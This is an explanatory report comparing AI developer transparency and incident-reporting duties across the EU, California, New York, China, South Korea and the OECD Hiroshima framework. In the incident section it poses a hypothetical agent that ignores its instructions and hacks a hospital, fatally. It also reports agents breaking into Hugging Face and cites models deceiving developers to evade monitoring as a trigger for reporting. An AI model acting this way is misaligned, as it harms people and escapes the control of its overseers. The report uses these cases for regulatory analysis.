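# Transparency and accountability standards for AI developers: is there a global standard, and is disclosure declining?

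## What do transparency and accountability mean for an AI developer?

A foundation model, which EU law calls a general-purpose AI model, is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The organisation that trains such a model is its developer. Most people use the model through a product, such as a chatbot, an office program or a hospital's software, and the company that built the product may know little more about the model than its customers do. The public relies mostly on what the developer chooses to publish for information about how it built and tested the model.

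Transparency means that outsiders can access information about a developer's models and practices. This definition does not specify which information, which outsiders or for what purpose.

### What outsiders want to know

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly scoring of developers led from Stanford, covers a model's supply chain, from the resources that go into it to the effects of its use. Its list of questions is a good guide to what to ask developers.

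Building a model begins with data. Developers collect text, images and code from public datasets and with their own web crawlers, license more from publishers, reuse their users' conversations, and generate some with other models. Authors want to know whether the training data includes their books, and users want to know whether it includes their chats. Business customers want to know whether the model could become the subject of a copyright dispute. Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion in 2025.

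Some of the data also comes from people who are paid to write or rate answers. Labour advocates want to know what these workers earn, where they live and what protections they have. The workers' instructions are of wider interest because a company has to write down in them what it considers a good answer.

Developers can also disclose compute, the amount of arithmetic that training requires, and the chips, electricity and water used to perform it. Environmental researchers want the energy figures. The research group Epoch AI calls the amount of arithmetic a useful proxy for a model's capabilities.

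Outsiders want to know what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for, and whether anyone else could repeat the tests. Train-test overlap, the extent to which the test questions were already in the training data, is easy to overlook. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory.

Disclosure about a model's release matters most to people who build on it. Developers update models after launch, and some serve a compressed ("quantised") version that costs less to run. A hospital that tested a model in March needs to know whether it is still using the same one in June.

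The last category is use and impact, which covers how many people use the model, in which countries, under which government contracts, and what goes wrong. The developer often holds information about this that nobody else could reconstruct. For example, testing Claude from outside would not have revealed a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recounts this case from a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse it had disrupted.

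Drawing on decades of work on corporate sustainability reports, Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a report should start from its readers and the decisions they face. Investors allocate capital, governments write or enforce rules, campaigners defend the people a product affects, and safety researchers choose what to study. Investors get little from the benchmark scores that help researchers. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is "material" if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. By that test, a developer can publish a great deal and still omit what a given reader needs.

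### Openness, public disclosure and private reporting

Transparency is different from openness, which is public access to the model itself, or at least to its weights, though people often confuse the two. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, but cannot learn from them what data it was trained on, how much electricity the developer used or how many users it has. In an index of developers' transparency, Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, were relatively opaque about their practices, while Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, was among the three most transparent. Open developers were more transparent on average, but neither property guarantees the other.

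Disclosures also differ in who receives the information. Public disclosure makes it available to anyone, including competitors and criminals. Private reporting limits it to a regulator, an evaluator or a customer, but the public then has to trust whoever receives it.

The choice is hardest for models that a company uses internally but has not released, including those it uses to do AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists four kinds of information developers could share about these models: their capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The paper acknowledges that more transparency about AI-run research could intensify the race between companies, but argues that better-informed regulators and third parties would oversee developers more effectively. This argument is stronger for private reporting than for public disclosure,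 because rivals would not see the private reports.

Developers can also use both channels for the same subject. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publicly reports measurements of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with about as much access to internal systems and data as its own risk teams have, which would let them verify the summary figures given to the public.

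### Model cards and system cards

Much of what developers disclose about individual models appears in two kinds of document. The older is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed at Google in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one- to two-page record to accompany any released model. Their template has nine sections, which cover the model's intended uses, the uses it is unfit for, the test data and the results, among other things. They were reacting to commercial face-recognition systems that were already in use when they were found to fail far more often on darker-skinned women. They therefore wanted developers to report results by group, and by combinations of groups, instead of as one average.

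The original model card template did not firmly require details about training data. Its training data section opens with the warning that such detail "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the authors add that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques.

System cards date from 2022, when *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues), a paper from Meta, proposed them as an overview of a system's components, how these interact and what data they use. They cover the whole system because a product such as a chatbot also has standing instructions, filters, and perhaps a search engine or access to a customer's files, and a model that is harmless alone may be risky when combined with these. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) makes this argument for businesses, which need to judge a model in the setting where they will run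 it. Developers of the most capable models have since come to use the term for the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for the image generator DALL-E 2 was an early example.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that outsiders have difficulty verifying the results in either document. The company that wants to sell the model also runs most of the tests and writes the card.

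### From disclosure to accountability

Accountability is a developer's duty to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* to give the word a narrower meaning than "good government". Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions, dispute the answers and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

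For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, even if the forum never punishes anyone. Without that possibility, the actor is merely providing information. Consequences can include fines, a forced resignation or damaging publicity. Bovens also says that transparency does not amount to accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

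A system card that a developer publishes voluntarily meets the first step of this sequence and little else. It is addressed to the general public, so no specific person or body has to read it, and a reader who finds a gap has no right to an answer. Journalists may still embarrass the company, which Bovens counts as a consequence. But the company decides what to include in the card and can change that in later ones.

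A transparency index does not close this gap. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that a company still earns the point for disclosing its wages if it reveals that it does not pay its workers a living wage. The researchers collect facts so that lawmakers and regulators, who have the power to act, can decide what should change.

Legal duties to disclose can also fall short. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three gaps in rules on training data. The first is a specification gap, a mismatch between the goal of a rule and the information it yields. For example, if an author suspects that a developer trained on her novel, a rule that makes the developer state whether its data includes copyrighted works tells her nothing about her own book. She would need to query the dataset and get a yes or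 no. The second is an enforcement gap. If the developer denies using any copyrighted books, testing the finished model will rarely settle the matter, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it on request. The third is an impact gap, because the developer may disclose everything truthfully and still not change what it does.

Accountability can also exist with little public disclosure. Every step Bovens describes is in place if a regulator receives a confidential report, can demand the underlying records and can fine the company. Citizens then depend on the regulator's competence and independence, so some public disclosure remains useful for checking the regulator's work.

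### What a reporting standard must settle

A reporting standard for AI developers has five matters to settle.

1. Who reports: which developers, and for which of their models, including any they use only internally.
2. What they report, in definitions tight enough that two companies with the same facts would give the same answer.
3. To whom: the public, a regulator, an outside evaluator, customers, or different items to each.
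4. How someone other than the developer checks the report.
5. What follows if a developer reports falsely, late or not at all.

The first three are enough for transparency. Accountability needs the other two as well.

A global standard must also cover the leading developers in the United States, China and Europe, and produce comparable answers. This does not require a single world law, because national rules with the same questions and definitions would be enough. A worldwide questionnaire would not produce comparable answers if each company responded in its own terms.

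AI companies' disclosures can be hard to compare even when the companies share data willingly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the trend in the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's curve and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data". But the companies compute the measure on different datasets, as Radar Digital noted in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so readers cannot compare one company's figures with the other's.

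### One number through the five points

Training compute is a good test case for transparency because it is a single number that the developer knows, at least roughly. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably fewer. He did not name the models, so outsiders still had to guess the figure for any single one, such as a Claude Opus 4 model.

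In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimated the number of operations used to pretrain a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each piece of text) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on). Nesov had earlier assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov's guess fell to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^25 operations. A well-informed outsider's estimate had fallen by a factor of four, from above the 10^26 threshold to below it.

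Some laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, so the regulator needs a developer's compute figure to know whether that developer must report it. A standard could avoid this problem by also using revenue, or by setting the reporting threshold well below the amount of compute that raises real concern.

Developers can count compute in several ways, so they need to define carefully what they report. Wan and colleagues ask separately about the final training run and the total including experiments, which can only be larger. McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Another company might leave those out. If a model starts from the weights of an earlier one, someone must decide whether to count the earlier run. Chips can also calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers,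 so the same total may represent different amounts of hardware and time.

Laboratories usually keep the amount of compute used to train each model secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on McCandlish's remarks. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure was a competitive disadvantage but judged the subject too important for continued secrecy. A standard could require developers to give a regulator the exact figure for each model and the public a range.

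Checking a developer's reported training compute requires records. Open weights would reveal the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, and a closed model reveals neither. An auditor inside the company could instead use the hardware to estimate how long training should have taken. Suppose the developer reports 7.3 × 10^25 operations on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that peak, the cluster performs 10^19 operations a second, and the run should have lasted about 84 days. If the logs record 200 days, the auditor can ask whether the report left something out or the chips stood idle.

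In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a figure of 6 × 10^23 operations for its model, along with energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, which lost it points on an index.

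## What must AI developers disclose by law?

AI21 lost points for not disclosing its compute and energy figures, but no law required it to publish them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. A company that offers a model like AI21's in Europe must keep both figures on file and give them to regulators on request, but the public has no right to see them.

The rules that matter most to the leading developers come from the EU, China, South Korea, California and New York. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most capable models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The table compares the main laws as of December 2026. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

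| Law and start date | Who reports | Public disclosure | Private reporting | Checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models (August 2025; fines from August 2026) | Developers of models on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data | Technical file on request; serious incidents for the largest models | The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
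| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Critical incidents; risks from internal use | No routine audit; protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 (January 2026) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, whatever their size | Summary of training data | Nothing | None specified | None specified |
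| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a statement of ownership | No routine audit; a new state office reviews incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| China's generative AI rules (August 2023; labelling from September 2025) | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Registration details; labels on AI output | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Review before launch; inspections | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |
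| South Korea's AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Companies that offer AI in Korea; safety duties from 10^26 operations | Notices to users; labels on AI output | Results of risk management for the largest models | Ministry investigations and orders | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

### The EU: eight duties, one public document

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 set a low threshold for what counts as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.

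Article 53 of the Act gives these developers four duties. They must write technical documentation for the authorities, give a shorter set of information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four more for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to break their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. Of the eight duties, only the training-data summary requires developers to publish anything.

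The technical documentation contains much of what outsiders want to know. Annex XI of the Act requires it to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, the origin of the data and how the developer filtered it, the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. For systemic-risk models, it must also include the developer's test methods and results. Companies that build on the model receive some of this, including the number of parameters and the type and origin of the data, but not the compute or energy figures. The authorities see the documentation only if they ask for it, and they must keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

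The public summary follows a template that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed data from rights holders and whether they trained on their users' conversations. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. A newspaper can use this list to check whether its website was a major source, but a novelist still cannot find out whether her book was in the data, a gap that Shen and colleagues identified in such rules.

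The template also requires only a rough figure for the amount of training data. Developers choose one of three ranges for text, and the top range is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Nesov's older and newer estimates for a Claude Opus model would both fall in that range, so the summary would not help an outsider estimate the model's training compute.

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for the technical documentation, which marks which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to companies building on the model. The form has no column for the public, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

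The safety chapter applies to systemic-risk models. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. Companies and their critics could reasonably disagree about when a summary is necessary.

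OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties but must show the Commission in another way that they meet them.

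Developers of open models are exempt from some disclosure requirements. A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information does not have to write the technical file or the information for companies that build on the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

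The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Its November 2025 simplification proposal included no delay for general-purpose models and mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the start date for rules on AI used in hiring.

### California and New York: companies publish their own rules

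Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, more of the required documents are public than under EU law. SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Legally, "catastrophic" refers only to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through a weapon of mass destruction,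 a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence to inform later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, explains this approach as a response to a dilemma for lawmakers: acting early could lock in bad rules, but waiting could leave the public exposed (Ziosi, 2026).

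This design is weak because a company with a vague framework has little to violate. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

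New York's RAISE Act has almost the same public duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that the amendment brought New York's definitions close to California's. Earlier drafts went further, but the final version does not require third-party audits or include whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

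The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires little disclosure from smaller developers. For each new frontier model, they must publish a report with their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most companies already put this on a product page. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

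Companies can black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has duties under the RAISE Act but faces no fine under it for a missing report.

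Both states also require large developers to report privately every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Each report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally, some of which may never reach the public. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and New York's to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

New York gives its office more powers and resources. A large developer must file a statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. It can also issue regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so disclosure could expand without another vote in the legislature.

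California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013. It has no compute or revenue threshold and covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since January 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, the dates of collection, and whether it contains copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. Unlike the EU template, the law does not require a list of web domains. It also sets no penalty and does not specify who enforces it, so a case would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

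California may soon rewrite SB 53. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state set the baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and expand incident reporting. Newsom had recently signed two bills that prepare for independent testing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The recommendations are not law, so for now developers write their own safety frameworks.

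### China: registration before launch

China's rules are older than the American ones and apply to services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes any general chatbot open to the public. The measures have no compute threshold, and they do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

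The filing process requires the provider to assess its training data, its outputs and its handling of forbidden questions before launch, and to submit the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under technical requirements from February 2024, providers had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. They also had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. A national standard replaced these requirements in November 2025.

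The tests covered 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of trade secrets, harm to personal rights and content that violates "core socialist values". They mainly tested what a chatbot might tell its users. A developer could pass them without learning much about whether its model could help build a biological weapon, the kind of danger the American state laws address.

The public sees little of the file. The regulator publishes a list of registered services, giving each one's name, company, company location and date. It had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. Providers must also display the registration on their product. Officials can inspect a service at any time and require the company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how workers labelled it, and how the algorithm works. The EU's AI Office has a similar power, but in China a company must also satisfy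 officials before launching a service.

Since September 2025, China has also required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a label that people can notice, and files to contain hidden data that identifies the provider. These labels help people recognise AI output, but they don't show how the developer built or tested the model.

### South Korea: notices to users and a high threshold

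South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its transparency duties concern users. Companies must tell people in advance that a product uses generative AI, label its output, and make realistic fakes clearly recognisable as fakes. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

The duties closest to SB 53 apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations and that meet further conditions on technology and impact. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but they do not have to publish a safety framework. When the Act took effect, officials said that no model yet met the conditions. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine would be trivial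 for a company able to train such a model.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a company sells an AI agent in Europe, California and New York. The company earns $2 billion a year, and the model behind the agent took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. While doing routine work for a customer, the agent ignores its instructions, breaks into the network of a hospital in Lyon and disables the system that dispenses drugs. A patient dies. The company learns this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

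| | Why the incident counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A death, and a serious cyberattack involving the model | 6 March for the cyberattack; 11 March for the death | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Same definition as California | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

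The EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice. The AI Act only requires a report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. If the hospital's systems are beyond repair, the first report could be due on 3 March. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

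New York's 72 hours begin when the company determines that a critical incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. If the agent is still inside other hospitals' networks and more patients could die, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to report to a suitable authority, such as the police.

If the hospital switched to paper records in time and nobody was hurt, the attack might still cost it $40 million, but that is far below the $1 billion threshold, and no loss of control would have caused death or injury. The company would then have to report in the US only if the model had deceived its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, it would still have to report the attack as a cybersecurity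 breach.

The result is similar if a criminal directs the agent and one patient dies. Neither state law defines "loss of control", so the company could argue that nobody lost control of a model that did what its user wanted. A single death is also below the threshold of 50. The EU definition depends on the harm, so the death would count no matter who gave the instructions.

After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether the law required a report. In December 2026, she introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the catastrophic-risk threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to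 disclose incidents like this one (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

Even when all three authorities receive a report, the public may not hear of it. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2028. California has a similar exemption and will publish annual summaries starting in 2027. In the EU, confidentiality rules protect the company's report. Anyone who wanted to know which company's agent had attacked the hospital would have to rely on the company, the hospital or a journalist to reveal it.

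### Where compute thresholds fail

Legislators use training compute to decide which models to cover because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities become clear only after testing. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. But a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models if developers become able to train them with less compute.

Anthropic's figure for its 2026 Claude models, which Kaplan also gave, puts most of them below the American threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anthropic's figure also includes later training, so it is roughly comparable, and most of these models appear to fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

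Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer. A developer qualifies if it has trained one model above the threshold, or even started a training run intended to exceed it, and the statement about "most" models is consistent with several being above it. In the thread on backslashN, Nesov guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations and that several Opus models had used fewer. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework, but the law requires it to cover only the company's frontier models.

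Under SB 53, Anthropic therefore does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases a Claude model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, or report a critical incident that involves only such a model. If the agent in the Lyon hospital had run on a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, Nesov's revised estimate for an Opus model, the developer would not have to report the patient's death to California or New York. It would have to report the death to the EU, because the model's training compute is seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anthropic says that some Claude models under 10^26 operations advanced the frontier of capabilities when they were released, so the gap is not limited to minor models.

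Later training can push a model over the compute threshold. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then updates it twice, using 2 × 10^25 operations each time, the total is 9 × 10^25 after the first update and 1.1 × 10^26 after the second. The second update makes it a frontier model, and the developer owes its first transparency report if it releases that version. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both keep training existing models this way. Outsiders could not tell when such a model had crossed the threshold unless the company told them.

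The laws are less clear about compute spent on other models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. Nesov suggests that one Opus model may have gained from Mythos in this way. The New York text counts compute used to train and modify the model itself and does not mention the larger model. The introductory part of the EU Act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which covers at least some of the compute used in distillation.

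Better algorithms also let developers train capable models while staying below the threshold. Nesov estimates that methods which became available in 2026 give about three times as much capability-relevant training for the same compute. If the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer with these methods could match it with about 10^26, and both state laws apply only above that number. DeepSeek's V3 is a strong model that falls far below the threshold. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, and the usual rule of multiplying the two by six gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

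Under both state laws, a company's revenue matters only if it has passed the compute threshold, so a developer that earns billions but keeps every model under 10^26 operations has no duties under either law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now supports lowering the threshold that determines which companies must publish safety plans and report incidents.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, based on its capabilities, its number of users and other criteria. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state agency will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

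Lawmakers could instead choose a measure closer to what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed pretraining loss as one basis for limits on AI development, and it could in principle also be used to trigger disclosure. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more capable without changing the measure used to decide whether it must report.

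## Is there an international reporting standard?

A developer that sells its model worldwide may have to report to authorities in the EU, California and China, which ask different questions. Several international texts could in principle provide a common set of questions. The most developed is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire for organisations that build or use advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs it for the G7. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) called it "the only global framework" for companies to report on their efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy.

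### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP, at their 2023 summit in Japan. That December they adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. They later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed it. The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Their study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution, is the most thorough outside review of the first reports.

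The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions on risk identification, security, public reporting, governance, labelling of AI output, safety research and social benefits. Most were about a company's practices, and hardly any required a fact about a particular model. For example, the OECD asked whether the organisation provides information about its training data sources "as appropriate". A developer could truthfully answer yes and link to a model card that mentions "public web pages". The OECD did not ask for a model's training compute, energy use, test scores or number of users.

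Organisations file online. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires them to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full.

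The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list of participants if it files late, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. The penalty is mild, and because OECD staff don't check the answers, someone else would first have to discover the problem.

### Who has filed, and who is missing

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, with 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 in 2026. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. Without those ten, the yearly total would not have grown.

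Few of the 44 organisations train the most capable models. The 44 include the operator of the Paris metro, an advertising company and a preparatory school in South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere all filed in 2026. Amazon filed in 2025 but not in 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

Chinese developers are not eligible, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The rules also exclude some countries that support the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 of them in January 2026, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. By March 2026, 66 countries had joined a group that endorses the Hiroshima process, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, but endorsement does not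 oblige a country's companies to report.

Companies have also been slow to keep their promises to file. When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026, it listed 56 organisations that had pledged to complete it. By the end of November, 21 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's site. Amazon and Mistral were among the 35 that did not. Nine of the organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again, and all nine were past the 12-month limit.

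### Can readers compare the answers?

In April 2025, Google and Anthropic both answered the first question, on how they define and classify AI risks. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in three paragraphs, describing the company's list of risks and the "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence that directs the reader to a section of the company's website. Anthropic did little more than this in 33 of its 39 answers.

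Anthropic keeps revising the website, so a reader who follows the 2025 report's links today cannot tell what the company was reporting then. For example, the report directs readers to a section called "Security During External Testing", but by July 2026 Anthropic had renamed that section and added later events to other sections. Even so, the website may well contain better information than a questionnaire would.

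Bogen and colleagues found similar problems across the 24 reports they reviewed. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as developers, six answered as users of other companies' AI, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's had 10, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to the study's appendix. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates.

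The companies chose how much to write, but Bogen and colleagues also blame the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. They noticed that companies with intense public scrutiny and plenty of staff to answer sometimes gave less detail than others and relied on documents they had already published.

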